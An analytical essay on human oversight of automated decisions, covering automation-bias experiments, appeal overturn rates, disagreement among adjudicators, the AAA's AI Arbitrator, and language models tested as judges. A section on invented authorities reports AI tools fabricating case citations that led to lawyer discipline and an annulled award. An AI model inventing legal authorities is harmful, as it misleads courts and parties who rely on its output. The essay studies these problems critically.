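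Some evidence suggests that artificial experiments exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found the bias in nine studies and none in four others. Many of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks that resembled their real work. This is a fair criticism of the older literature, but it doesn't explain the result of the trial in Pakistan, where doctors were diagnosing patients, though the patients were fictional. The loan applicant's reviewer would also be an expert, but would have 200 files to clear.

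### Errors in applying a rule

Most of these experiments concern predictions or diagnoses. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to disputes over norms because some of its planted errors broke a written rule. Its 2,784 participants checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from company reports. Each participant marked every AI figure in ten tables as correct or incorrect. The rules for a valid figure were at the bottom of every screen.

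Participants caught 82% of typing errors and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules, less than the 50% they would have caught by guessing at random. In another table, the AI figure was right, but only 21% of participants accepted it. Seeing why it was right required knowing the difference between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity.

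The participants were not specialists, and each of these rules had a correct answer, whereas the question of what counts as "income" does not. Still, the pattern is a concern for a bank that relies on ordinary staff to spot disputes over norms. A clerk will probably notice that the software has recorded wages of 2,000 as 200, but is less likely to notice that an allowance meets the policy's description of income, even with the policy open.

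### When a reviewer does more harm than good

A reviewer who catches errors can still make decisions worse overall by changing correct ones. *EduPanel* (2026) reports a test in which experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of planted errors and objected to 10% of correct ratings. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors.

Suppose a bank's reviewers had the same rates and reversed every decision they objected to.

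| Files the reviewers see | Wrong before review | Errors corrected | Correct decisions spoiled | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 decisions, 10% wrong | 100 | 44 | 90 | 146 |
| 1,000 contested decisions, 40% wrong | 400 | 176 | 60 | 284 |

At these rates, review helps only if more than about 18.5% of the decisions reviewed are wrong. Having a person check every decision of a fairly accurate system can therefore increase the number of errors, while the same person helps with contested decisions as long as people contest wrong decisions more often than right ones. This favours spending reviewers' time on contested decisions over having staff confirm every refusal, although it does not help people who never complain.

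Excessive distrust of algorithms, the opposite of automation bias, is also common. Barot (2024), in *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, reviewed the research for the CNIL, France's data-protection authority, and found evidence of both. In one psychiatric study, clinicians who received an algorithm's recommendations chose treatments about as well as those who did not, and both groups did worse than the algorithm alone. When the algorithm's recommendation was wrong, clinicians who saw it did worse than those who had none. In forecasting experiments, by contrast, people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes chose human forecasts instead, even when those were wrong up to twice as often.

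Barot also points out that a bare score is hard to evaluate, because checking it usually means repeating the calculation that produced it. A written definition of income is far easier to examine, so a reviewer in a dispute over norms has one advantage if the operator shows her the definition.

### What reduces automation bias

#### Deciding before seeing the result

The most promising remedy is to have the reviewer form a view before she sees the software's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier experiments that found this reduces over-reliance. In a related experiment in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), people estimated a quantity and were shown a potentially misleading figure either before or after the background information. The estimates of those who saw the figure first were on average about 51% of the way from it to the true value, compared with 68% for those who saw it afterwards.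 If the figure was 100 and the true value was 200, this would correspond to estimates of about 151 and 168. Seeing the figure later reduced its influence but did not remove it. The participants were making general estimates, not reviewing decisions about people.

Barot compares five ways of combining a human with a system and prefers two of them. In one, the system gives its suggestion only after the human has considered the case. In the other, the human and the system decide separately and a third party resolves any disagreement, ideally without knowing which answer came from the human. The drawback of both is that people may defend their first answer once they have committed to it. Experts in the *EduPanel* test rarely revised their own ratings, even though they could often recognise a faulty AI rating.

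An arbitrator can't be fully blind to the outcome of a contested decision, since nobody contests an approval. The bank could fix this by mixing in some approved applications and removing the outcome from every file. More simply, it could ask the arbitrator whether an allowance of this kind counts as income before showing her the ratio. It should also hold back the lending department's comments. Barot describes a study in which bad advice made doctors' diagnoses worse, whether the doctors thought it came from a person or an AI system. This suggests that reading any recommendation first can distort a judgement.

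#### Time, training and incentives

In Beck and colleagues' statistical models, people who spent longer on the task were more accurate and overlooked fewer errors, but they also objected to more figures that were correct. Participants chose their own pace, so careful people may simply have taken longer. The raw correlation between time and accuracy was close to zero. Barot cites research in which very short deadlines made people more likely to follow the algorithm's suggestion, so giving reviewers more than a minute or so is sensible, although nobody has shown how much more they need.

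The doctors in Pakistan made errors despite 20 hours of training. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have reduced the problem without removing it. Barot describes more specific training, in which people practise on examples where the system is reliable and examples where it is confidently wrong. This training made them better at deciding when to rely on the system. A bank's version could include past refusals that arbitrators overturned because of a disputed norm.

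In *Bias in the Loop*, half of the participants could earn a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the top 10% for accuracy, but they were no more accurate than the others. The bonus was small, and a reviewer's career prospects could be a much stronger incentive. Participants who were sceptical of AI did better, mostly because they overlooked fewer errors.

Beck and colleagues also required half of the participants to supply the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's. This group rejected fewer wrong figures, but their overall accuracy did not fall because they also rejected fewer correct ones. Many operators likewise make disagreeing more work than agreeing, by asking reviewers to justify overturning a decision but letting them confirm one with a click. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring written reasons for both, and auditing a sample of agreements to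 check for rubber-stamping. Equalising the effort seems right, but the experiment did not test written reasons.

#### Warnings and reasons against

A warning about a particular recommendation can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, three of which contained serious planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a green, yellow or red rating for each case, based on the average of assessments by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be small.

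The doctors improved partly by relying on additional models, which works if those models don't share the first one's mistake. In the loan case, the additional models would share the bank's definition of income and would probably all indicate that the refusal was correct.

Giving the reviewer an argument for the opposite result would be more useful for disputes over norms. These experiments tested only explanations of the system's own answer, which sometimes increase over-reliance and mainly help when checking the answer is easier than solving the problem from scratch. An applicant who contests a decision already writes a reason against it. An operator could make better use of that reason by putting the applicant's letter at the front of the file and the software's result at the back, and then check whether that changes any rulings.

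### What reviewers can see and change in German banks

Unlike laboratory participants, bank employees often cannot reject the advice they receive. In *Crediting Humans*, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) studied consumer lending in Germany for the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin. They held a roundtable with 13 experts and then interviewed 19 people, ten of whom worked for lenders.

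The software they describe follows fixed rules the bank's management has set and presents each result as a traffic light. Green means the front-desk adviser should generally approve the loan, and red means he should refuse it. Yellow sends the application to a risk analyst, who can consider additional information and decide largely independently of the system. HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025) adds that front-desk staff can see credit scores and other data but, apart from exceptional cases, have no authority to decide where the data are clear.

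Some staff find ways around the form. One banker had a couple on parental leave who wanted a mortgage, and a colleague agreed to process their application by hand. Another described a man who had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension began. He had plenty of money for the gap, but the system recorded no income. Züger and colleagues consider handling special cases a separate role for humans, and it is very close to what the loan applicant needs.

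But she might not get it. Her ratio of 45% is well above the 40% limit, so a system of this kind would probably show red. A yellow light signals uncertainty about the borrower, and the software has no way to signal uncertainty about the definition of income. Her application would stay with an adviser who can see the problem but has to persuade someone else to make an exception. A borderline applicant with no dispute over norms would go straight to an analyst with real discretion.

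Discretion can also work against the applicant. One adviser complained that credit departments sometimes reject a customer because another business in the same sector once defaulted. Staff also misunderstood their tools, and some who used the system every day wrongly thought it was AI. Promotion rules, bonus rules and fear of the consequences of a wrong decision affected how much risk staff were willing to take. The interviews show how reviewers work, but Züger and colleagues did not measure how often the reviewers were right.

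### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

Operators and their critics both often quote overturn rates. These rates depend on who appeals as well as on how good the decisions were, and the people who appeal are not a random sample.

Medicare Advantage plans, which are private health plans within Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older and disabled people, often require approval before treatment. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers wholly or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7%. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and the insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials. Not all of the denials were automated. KFF mentions that insurers use AI to review requests, but the data do not show how many denials involved it.

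That makes about 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals. The reversals amount to 80.7% of appeals but only 9.3% of all denials. The share of denials that were wrong depends mostly on the ones that nobody appealed. If $a$ is the share of denials that people appeal, $o$ the overturn rate and $u$ the unknown error rate among the rest, and every appeal reached the right answer, the overall error rate is

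$$e = a \cdot o + (1 - a) \cdot u$$

With KFF's figures, this is $0.093 + 0.885u$.

| Error rate among denials nobody appealed | Error rate among all denials |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9.3% |
| 20% | 27.0% |
| 80.7%, the same as among appeals | 80.7% |
| 100% | 97.8% |

The data are compatible with every row. People with strong cases have more reason to appeal, which would make $u$ lower than 80.7%. But as Green notes, many people lack the means or knowledge to ask for a review, and their cases may be just as strong. Patients at Kaiser appealed 1.6% of denials and won 51.0% of those appeals, while Centene reversed 95.5% of appealed denials. These overturn rates could reflect the first decisions, the appeals process or the kind of patient who appeals, so comparing insurers does not show which row is correct.

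A reversal does not prove that the first decision was a mistake. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked documents that the doctor supplied later, in which case both the denial and the later approval were correct. The 80.7% reversal rate is therefore weak evidence that insurers' reviewers are good at catching errors, although it shows that they do not always uphold their employer's decisions.

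An audit would answer the question much better. An insurer could draw 400 denials at random from those nobody had appealed and have independent doctors decide them afresh. If the doctors found 80 wrong, the estimate of $u$ would be 20%, give or take about four points, and the overall rate would be about 27%. Social media platforms could do the same for removals that users never contest, since the overturn rates of Europe's dispute bodies also reflect only contested decisions.

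### Disagreement among human adjudicators

Such an audit depends on the auditors agreeing about what counts as a wrong decision. In a dispute over norms they may not agree, and if they don't, a reviewer who disagrees with the software or a colleague has not necessarily made an error. Researchers can still measure how much the outcome depends on who decides.

US asylum decisions are the best-known example. Immigration judges decide whether an applicant has a well-founded fear of persecution, and courts largely assign cases without regard to their merits. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analysed about 140,000 of their decisions and found that one judge in the Miami court granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. These are the extremes of one court, but later work found large gaps even after adjusting for differences between cases. In 2016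 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, estimated that a typical applicant's chance of asylum could vary by around 50 percentage points depending on the judge.

Some of this disagreement among judges is about facts, such as whether an applicant is telling the truth, and some is about norms, such as how much harassment amounts to persecution. Outcome data cannot separate the two. A bank's arbitrators would have a narrower task, but they might still disagree about the allowance.

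Panels reduce the spread in rulings less than one might expect. Suppose half of a large pool of arbitrators rule for 80% of similar applicants and the other half for 20%. If three arbitrators are drawn at random and vote independently, three-quarters of panels will be mixed and will rule for about 70% or 30% of applicants. The other quarter will be all one type and will rule for about 90% or 10%, which are more extreme rates than any single arbitrator's. An operator could avoid these extremes by deliberately mixing its panels.

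Real judges also influence one another. In *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals*, Sunstein, Schkade and Ellman (2004) found that in several areas of law American judges voted more moderately when they sat with two colleagues appointed by the other party, and more extremely when they sat with two from their own side. This is another argument for mixed panels, if the operator can tell in advance how its arbitrators lean.

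There is less evidence about the effect of publishing reasons. In 2002 the US government let single members of the Board of Immigration Appeals, which hears appeals from immigration judges, decide many cases that had required three members, often without a full written opinion. *Refugee Roulette* reports that asylum seekers' success rate at the Board then fell sharply. The effect of dropping panels and reasons is hard to isolate because the government was also reducing the Board's membership, and a lower success rate does not show that the spread in decisions widened.

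Immigration judges have to follow published precedents, but the gap in Miami still arose. When a precedent defines persecution in general terms, two judges can follow it and still disagree about the next applicant. In the loan case, a published ruling that an allowance with five years left counts as income would settle more cases than one requiring lenders to treat allowances fairly.

### Checking predictions and choosing between norms

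Reviewers follow wrong advice, reject good advice and disagree with each other, which at face value gives operators little reason to pay for human review. But most of the studies tested people checking predictions or diagnoses for which the researchers knew the correct answer. Green defines human oversight as judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a specific prediction or decision. He extends his conclusion to reviews that people request afterwards, but supports it with the same research on judging algorithms' outputs. An arbitrator deciding whether an equal-treatment statute overrides a lending policy has a different task, and she hears arguments from both sides.

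Human reviewers sometimes correct automated decisions well. The tribunal members who heard Robodebt appeals rejected income averaging in about four out of five rulings. They had legal training, a broad mandate and no employer with a stake in the result. These were contested cases, so they are weak evidence of how well the same people would have done as routine checkers.

The reply has limits, because software can also influence how people weigh competing considerations. Green cites experiments in which judges, law students and members of the public made simulated decisions about bail or sentencing. Seeing a risk score led them to give more weight to risk relative to other considerations, although nobody had told them to change their priorities. A ratio of 45% in red at the top of the loan file might similarly lead an arbitrator to think more about over-indebtedness and less about equal treatment.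 The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability, so experiments are needed to find out how far it affects rulings on norms.

Researchers could test whether software influences arbitrators without knowing the right answer to a dispute. They could give 400 trained arbitrators the same loan file, policy, statute and arguments, and ask whether an allowance counts as income. Half would be told that the bank's software had counted the allowance, and half that it had left the allowance out. If 60% of the first group and 40% of the second ruled that the allowance was income, the software's choice would have shifted the rulings by 20 percentage points. If the two groups ruled alike, the arbitrators would be exercising independent judgement, however much they disagreed with one another.

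## Letting an AI system decide the dispute

An operator that doubts its human reviewers could let an AI system make the ruling instead. The American Arbitration Association, a not-for-profit body that administers private arbitrations, came close to this in November 2025 when it opened its AI Arbitrator, which drafts rulings for a human arbitrator to revise and sign. It handles commercial disputes, such as a builder's claim for an unpaid invoice, rather than challenges to automated decisions. These disputes can still be about norms, since a builder and a client may agree on every date and payment but disagree about what their contract means by "completion".

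### From claim to award

Both sides have to opt in. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the claimant files online and pays $2,500, which covers the association's fees and the human arbitrator's pay. The respondent has 10 business days to agree. If the respondent refuses, the claimant gets the money back, and the case can go through the association's traditional process if the contract provides for it. By agreeing, the parties consent to the AI system making "a preliminary decision".

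The case then goes through four stages.

1. Submissions. The claimant files a statement with evidence and legal authorities, the respondent answers, and the claimant replies. Each has 10 business days. Neither the AI system nor the human arbitrator considers anything else.
2. Summaries. The system summarises the claims, exhibits and law, and produces a timeline and a list of key issues. The parties correct its account of their own submissions and comment on the rest.
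3. Analysis. The human arbitrator edits the list of issues. The system analyses each one, and the arbitrator gives feedback on the analysis.
4. Award. The system drafts an award with brief reasons. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of it, then signs and issues it.

The AI system also picks the human arbitrator from the association's roster. A party can object on grounds such as bias, and the association then replaces the arbitrator.

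According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, a web page for prospective users, the parties never see the analysis of the issues or the draft award. They can therefore catch factual errors, such as a misread invoice, but not errors in how the system interprets a norm. Suppose a contract requires "written notice" of a delay, and the builder sent a text message. Both sides approve the system's correct summary of these facts, and the system then decides that a text message is not written notice. Only the human arbitrator can question that interpretation before it becomes final. Letting the parties comment on the draft would add a week or two to the process, but it would let them argue about the point that decides the case.

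The order of the stages also invites automation bias, because the arbitrator reads the system's analysis before writing anything of her own. The Mondaq article *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* notes that the association had published no firm guidance on how deeply she must review the submissions and the award. The $2,500 fee sets a rough limit on her time. If $1,500 of it went to an arbitrator who charges $400 an hour, that would cover less than four hours.

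Once the arbitrator has signed the award, she can correct only clerical, typographical and calculation errors, and the winner can ask a court to enforce it. The parties can instead agree at the start that the award will be advisory. The association keeps the awards confidential, so the next builder cannot cite a ruling on text messages.

### Training, limits and results

The National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) reports that the association trained the system on more than 1,500 of its past construction awards and refined it with help from arbitrators and construction lawyers. The awards provide relevant examples, but they also reflect how the arbitrators who wrote them interpreted disputed norms. If most of those arbitrators read notice clauses strictly, the system has probably learned to do so too. A party who wanted to challenge that strict reading could not look up the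 awards it came from.

At launch the service took only two-party construction cases that an arbitrator could decide on documents, without live witnesses. In October 2025 the American Arbitration Association answered "Not yet" in *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* when asked whether the service suited complex or subjective cases. During 2026 it added other commercial cases, still with two parties and documents only. According to the association's *Release Notes* from July 2026, the platform accepts only claims for money and offers no binding arbitration in California. The loan applicant could not use such a service, because the bank would have to agree to it and she is asking for a loan rather than damages.

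The published results concern speed and cost. Before the launch, the association said early testing had shown 20–25% faster resolution and savings of at least 35%. On its current page, it describes nearly the same figures as "early results". But according to *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), a report by the American law firm Quinn Emanuel, the service had not produced any awards by March 2026, so the figures originally came from tests rather than live disputes.

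Another law firm's account, Akin Gump's *International Arbitration*, reports that the association projects a typical case will take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75. That would be a 40–50% reduction, about twice what the association advertises. The rules allow 45 business days, or nine weeks, before counting the time for feedback on the summaries: 10 business days for the respondent to agree, three rounds of submissions, and 5 business days for the award. The projection therefore depends on parties filing well before their deadlines.

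None of these figures measures the quality of the awards. The American Arbitration Association could publish how often human arbitrators change the outcome of a draft, but a low rate could mean either that the drafts are good or that the reviewers are passive. The July release notes list known faults. One page may wrongly indicate that the claimant submitted no position statement, and the analysis of a key issue may fail to appear. The association asks users who notice such a fault to contact it so that it can confirm that the arbitrator has everything. This check matters more when there is no hearing, because at a hearing an arbitrator who had missed the claimant's statement would soon find out.

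In August 2026, the private dispute-resolution company ADR Chambers (2026) launched aiADR, a Canadian small-claims service that gives the human less to do. Its AI system makes the findings of fact and law and reaches the decision, and a human arbitrator then confirms that the reasoning is sound. This is close to a deferential standard of review. In the loan case, a competent lawyer could write sound reasons either for counting the disability allowance as income or for leaving it out. A reviewer who checks only for soundness would approve either ruling, leaving the choice of norm to the system.

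### Language models as judges in experiments

Researchers have compared language models with real judges by giving both the same fictional case. The first such comparison builds on an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn published in 2016. They gave 31 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal in an international war crimes case. They randomly varied whether the defendant was sympathetic or unsympathetic and whether a precedent supported or opposed the lower court's decision. The defendant's character had a large effect on the judges' rulings even though it was legally irrelevant, while the precedent had no detectable effect. Yet the judges discussed the precedent and policy in their written reasons and did not mention the defendant's character.

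Eric Posner and Shivam Saran repeated this experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Judge AI* (2025). Unlike the judges, GPT-4o followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character, much as law students had done with the same materials. Posner and Saran tried to prompt it to behave more like the judges, but failed. They called it a formalist judge, one who applies the legal materials and leaves other considerations aside.

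The personal details that varied in this experiment were all legally irrelevant, so GPT-4o was right to ignore them. An appeal should not depend on whether the judge likes the defendant. But the experiment does not show whether the model would take into account a personal circumstance that the law makes relevant, as an equal-treatment statute does with the loan applicant's disability.

The 31 judges had different training and temperaments, while running GPT-4o hundreds of times is more like asking one judge the same question hundreds of times. The repeated runs measure how consistent GPT-4o is, but they are weak evidence of how other models would rule. The original study had also been in print for years, so a model may have encountered discussions of it in training.

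Posner and Saran's later paper, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), deals more directly with vague norms. It uses an experiment by Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann in which 61 federal judges had 50 minutes to decide which state's law governed a claim after a car accident. Some judges had to apply a rule that the law of the place of the accident governs. Others had to apply a standard that selects the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. The experiment also varied which outcome the law favoured and which party was more sympathetic.

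GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so about half the time, roughly what chance would produce with two possible answers. But "correct" means something different in the two versions. Under the rule, a judge who picks the other state has made a mistake. A standard deliberately leaves room for judgement, so a judge who departs from the researchers' answer may have given more weight to a different connection with the dispute.

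The same contrast can arise in the loan case. "Income means wages" is a rule, under which the applicant's ratio is 45%. "Income means money reasonably available for repayments" is a standard, under which her ratio depends on how much of the allowance she needs for care. Even if a model applied this standard consistently to a thousand such applicants, it would still have had to decide what "reasonably available" means. The applicant could fairly ask to see that choice and dispute it. Consistency is valuable once someone has made the choice openly, but it cannot show that the choice was right.

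Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman foresaw this problem in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019), predicting that AI adjudication would encourage "codified justice", in which standardised outcomes take priority over discretion in individual cases. Posner and Saran's results fit that prediction, although two experiments with fictional cases are weak evidence for how a whole legal system would change.

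Both experiments tested OpenAI models before the company began to release its current flagship, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. A more capable model should follow a clear rule more easily, but it may not be less formalist, because formalism also depends on how developers train the model and what users ask of it.

### Whether people accept an AI judge

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Daniel Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia tested how fair people find AI judges. In two experiments, ordinary people rated legal proceedings that were the same except for features such as whether the judge was a human or an AI system. They rated the human proceedings as fairer. The gap shrank when the AI judge gave the parties a hearing or when its decision was easier to interpret. In some versions, people rated an AI proceeding no less fair than a human one. Holding a hearing can therefore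 bring an AI judge closer in perceived fairness to a human judge who decides from papers alone.

The gap seemed to come mainly from beliefs about how accurate the outcome would be and how thoroughly the judge would consider the case. Doubts about whether a party could speak, or whether the judge understood her perspective, mattered less. If so, people should become more comfortable with AI judges as they come to believe these judges are accurate.

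The hiring experiment by Wang and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this, because its participants knew each system's error rate and still strongly preferred a human decision. They may have distrusted the stated rates, or they may want a human for reasons other than accuracy. Hiring also differs from a trial in that a job applicant wants an employer's favourable judgement, whereas a party to a lawsuit claims that a norm entitles her to win.

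The AI Arbitrator works only from documents, so the parties lose the hearing, which was one of the two features that helped. The feedback stage partly makes up for this by letting them see whether the system understood them. In a dispute over norms, it would be more useful to let them respond to the system's proposed interpretation, which they never see.

All of this evidence is about whether people accept a procedure, and they can accept a bad one. An AI judge could hold a courteous hearing, thank the loan applicant for explaining her care costs, and then apply a definition of income that excludes the allowance no matter what she said.

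### Invented authorities and undisclosed use

A more immediate worry is that AI systems make things up. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* notes that several lawyers have faced discipline for citing cases that an AI tool invented, and that judges have faced criticism for AI-related errors in their rulings. Courts have begun to consider what happens when an arbitrator's award contains such errors.

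In *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec* (2026 QCCS 1360), decided on 22 April 2026, the Superior Court of Quebec annulled an award because the arbitrator had relied on authorities that did not exist. ARIHQ is an association of residences that house and support people on behalf of Quebec's public health system, and Santé Québec is the agency that runs the system. An error of law alone would not have been enough, because Quebec's Code of Civil Procedure does not let a court reconsider the merits of an arbitrator's decision and allows annulment only on a short list of grounds.

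There is good reason to distinguish an invented authority from a legal error. Parties who choose arbitration agree to be bound by the arbitrator's reading of the law, and so accept the risk that it will be wrong, but they do not agree to be bound by law that nobody made. Neither side can answer an imaginary case, because neither could have found it. The defect would be the same if a careless human had invented the citations.

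Suppose an arbitrator decides the loan case under similar law. If he misreads the equal-treatment statute and rules that it does not apply to lenders, the award stands and the applicant loses. If he rules for her but cites a non-existent tribunal decision that disability allowances are income, the bank can have the award annulled, even if a correct reading of the statute would also have favoured her. She would then have to start again, and the invented citation would have harmed her more than the bank.

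A clerk with a legal database could confirm that ten cited cases exist in under an hour. Anyone who reviews an AI system's draft should do this first, but it doesn't replace a review of the ruling, because a draft can cite ten real decisions and misread all of them. A court that cannot reconsider the merits will generally leave the result in place. The human arbitrator may therefore be the last person able to correct a misreading, so a thorough review matters more here than in a court whose judgments people can appeal.

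*LaPaglia v. Valve* raised the different question of whether an arbitrator may secretly leave the decision to an AI system. John LaPaglia, who had bought computer games through Valve's online store, lost an arbitration against the company in January 2025. That April he asked a federal court in California to set the award aside, alleging that the arbitrator had used AI to write it. He pointed to factual claims in the award that were untrue or absent from the record, and to a story the arbitrator had told about using ChatGPT to write a short article. LaPaglia argued that an arbitrator who hands over the decision exceeds the powers the parties gave him.

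The court did not decide that question, so neither side can cite the case as authority. The case does show how hard the allegation would be to prove. LaPaglia's lawyers had given part of the award to ChatGPT, which labelled it as likely AI-generated. That is poor evidence, because language models are unreliable at identifying who wrote a text. An invented citation is much easier to prove, since anyone can search for the cited case and fail to find it.

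The AI Arbitrator's rules avoid this problem because the parties are told about the system's role and consent to it in advance. A party could hardly complain later that an AI system wrote the first draft. She could still complain that the human arbitrator signed the draft without reading it, but this would be as hard for her to prove as it would have been for LaPaglia, because only the association and the arbitrator can see what changed between the draft and the award.

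### Judging a ruling by its reasons

Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, defends AI judges in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019). He argues that people should judge a decision by how persuasive its reasons are, regardless of who or what wrote them. In his view, if a program's opinions are as persuasive to expert readers as a competent judge's, it does not matter whether the program understands law the way a person does. He proposes a contest in which the program and several humans write opinions on the same cases, and experts compare the opinions without knowing who wrote which. A program that does at least as well as the average human would qualify.

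This approach suits disputes over norms better than it first seems. No later event will show whether "income" includes a disability allowance, so people have to judge the decision mainly by the quality of the reasons given for it. They already judge human arbitrators this way.

A human judge's written reasons can conceal what influenced her ruling. In the war crimes experiment, the judges wrote about precedent and policy, but it was the defendant's character that swayed their decisions. It is therefore inconsistent to accept human judges but reject AI judges because a model's reasons might be only text generated to fit the result.

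But persuasiveness is a less reliable test than Volokh needs. An invented precedent makes an opinion more persuasive until somebody looks it up, so the evaluators would also have to check the sources. More seriously, a language model can argue either side. Suppose evaluators read two opinions by the same model, one that counts the allowance as income and one that does not, and rate each 8 out of 10. The scores would show that the model writes well, but would give the bank and the applicant no way to choose between the rulings.

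Volokh could fairly answer that a skilled human lawyer can also write both opinions. But the legal system leaves the choice between them to a judge, whose authority comes from a statute or from the parties' agreement. The losing side has to accept the ruling partly because of that authority. Volokh's contest could show that a program can write rulings competently. Somebody would still have to make its rulings binding and decide whether they bind only the two parties or everyone with a disability allowance.

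### Whether an independent system can be the referee

Diakopoulos's objection to AI systems arbitrating disputes over their own decisions is very strong when the bank uses its own software to judge the loan applicant's complaint. The software applies the definition of income that she is challenging, and the bank controls the instructions the software would follow in reconsidering the decision.

An ombudsman could avoid much of this conflict of interest by selecting and running an AI system from another developer. That system would not have made the original decision, and its developer would gain nothing from upholding the refusal. The ombudsman would still have to give the system a mandate, as it would a human arbitrator. The objection about conflicts of interest therefore does not rule out an independent AI system.

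The ombudsman's model may make the same assumptions as the bank's, even if it comes from a different supplier, because developers train their models on much of the same public text. If most writing about lending treats income as wages, both models may do so too, even though no company arranged it. Researchers could test for this by giving the loan file to five models from different developers and to 30 human arbitrators. If all five models ruled for the bank while the humans split 18 to 12, the models' agreement should not count as five separate opinions. The result would show that using a different supplier had added little variety, though it would not prove the models wrong.

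A single AI system would also hide disagreement that human arbitrators make visible. Suppose 200 applicants a year raise the same dispute about an allowance, and 40% of human arbitrators would count it as income. If the ombudsman assigns the cases at random, about 80 applicants win and 120 lose, which is unfair because people with identical finances get different results. An AI system that always reads the policy the same way would avoid this. But if it always rules for the bank, all 200 lose, and a court or regulator sees no inconsistent rulings to show that the norm is open to question and that someone needs to settle the definition.

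An AI arbitrator can also favour whoever uses it most. The American Arbitration Association (2026) sells a companion tool, the Resolution Simulator, which gives one party a non-binding decision based on the same reasoning and analysis as the AI Arbitrator. This helps the party decide whether to settle. If an ombudsman offered a similar tool, a bank with 200 disputes a year could test different versions of its argument and learn which wording tends to win. An applicant with one dispute has little reason to do the same. Large companies already learn how individual human arbitrators tend to decide, but they cannot ask one to decide the same case 50 times before it begins.

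The part of the objection about authority is the hardest to answer. Two companies that freely choose an AI system to interpret their contract can give it whatever authority they like, since the ruling mainly affects them. The loan applicant has no comparable choice if the bank puts an AI arbitration clause in its standard terms. Her dispute may also depend on an equal-treatment statute that protects other people too, and the bank cannot give a system the authority to decide what that statute means for everyone.

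The American Arbitration Association's *The AAA AI Arbitrator* argues that AI does not bring professional responsibility or institutional accountability to a decision as a human arbitrator does. The association sells human arbitration, so it has an interest in making this claim. The claim is also incomplete, because an institution can take responsibility for a machine. The tribunal in the Air Canada case held the airline responsible for its chatbot, and an ombudsman could likewise answer for an AI system's rulings, pay for the system's mistakes and withdraw it if it performed badly.

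The ombudsman could not answer for a choice of norm that no one there had considered. If the system decides that care money is income and the applicant's lawyer asks why, replying that the system's reasons were persuasive is not enough. Someone at the ombudsman's office has to read those reasons, agree or disagree with them, and be able to change the ruling. An independent system could draft the best case for each side and test both against earlier rulings, but the person who adopts one of those cases would still be the arbitrator.

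## A rule for choosing between automated and human resolution

An arbitrator needs time to read an AI system's reasons before adopting them, and an operator with thousands of disputes a year cannot pay for that time in every case. The operator therefore needs a rule for deciding which disputes to leave to software and which to refer to an arbitrator.

Let $c$ be the cost of handling one dispute, $e$ the chance of a wrong result and $L$ the loss if the result is wrong. The subscript $H$ stands for human resolution and $A$ for automated resolution. Counting the expected loss from mistakes, a human ruling costs $c_H + e_H L$ on average and an automated one costs $c_A + e_A L$. The operator should therefore refer a dispute when

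$$(e_A - e_H) \times L > c_H - c_A$$

The left side is the loss a human can be expected to prevent, and the right side is the extra cost of using one.

The costs and error rates in this example are invented. An arbitrator costs 120 per dispute and is wrong 12% of the time, while software costs 1 and is wrong 20% of the time. Referral to an arbitrator costs 119 more and lowers the chance of error by 8 percentage points, so it is worthwhile when the loss from an error, $L$, exceeds 119/0.08, or 1,487.50. The loan applicant stands to lose 720 if she has to borrow elsewhere. Referring her dispute would prevent an expected loss of only 57.60, which is less than the extra 119, so on this calculation alone the software would resolve it.

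The threshold rises sharply as the gap between the two error rates narrows. If overwork raises the arbitrator's error rate to 18%, the gap shrinks to 2 points and the threshold rises to 5,950. At 20%, there is no gap, so no loss is large enough to justify a referral.

### One ruling for 500 disputes

Suppose 500 people have the same dispute over a norm, and each stands to lose 60. Referring one dispute to a human would cost 119 more than using software and prevent an expected loss of 4.80 in that dispute. Referring all 500 would cost 59,500 more and prevent an expected loss of 2,400.

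But the 500 disputes all raise the same question, so the operator can refer a single test case and apply the ruling to everyone. The loss at stake is then 30,000, and spending the same 119 prevents an expected loss of 2,400. If the operator corrects only the one decision, as the department did in Robodebt, the benefit falls back to 4.80. The test case pays for itself once the ruling covers 25 people. In the loan case, where each applicant stands to lose 720, the ruling needs to cover only three.

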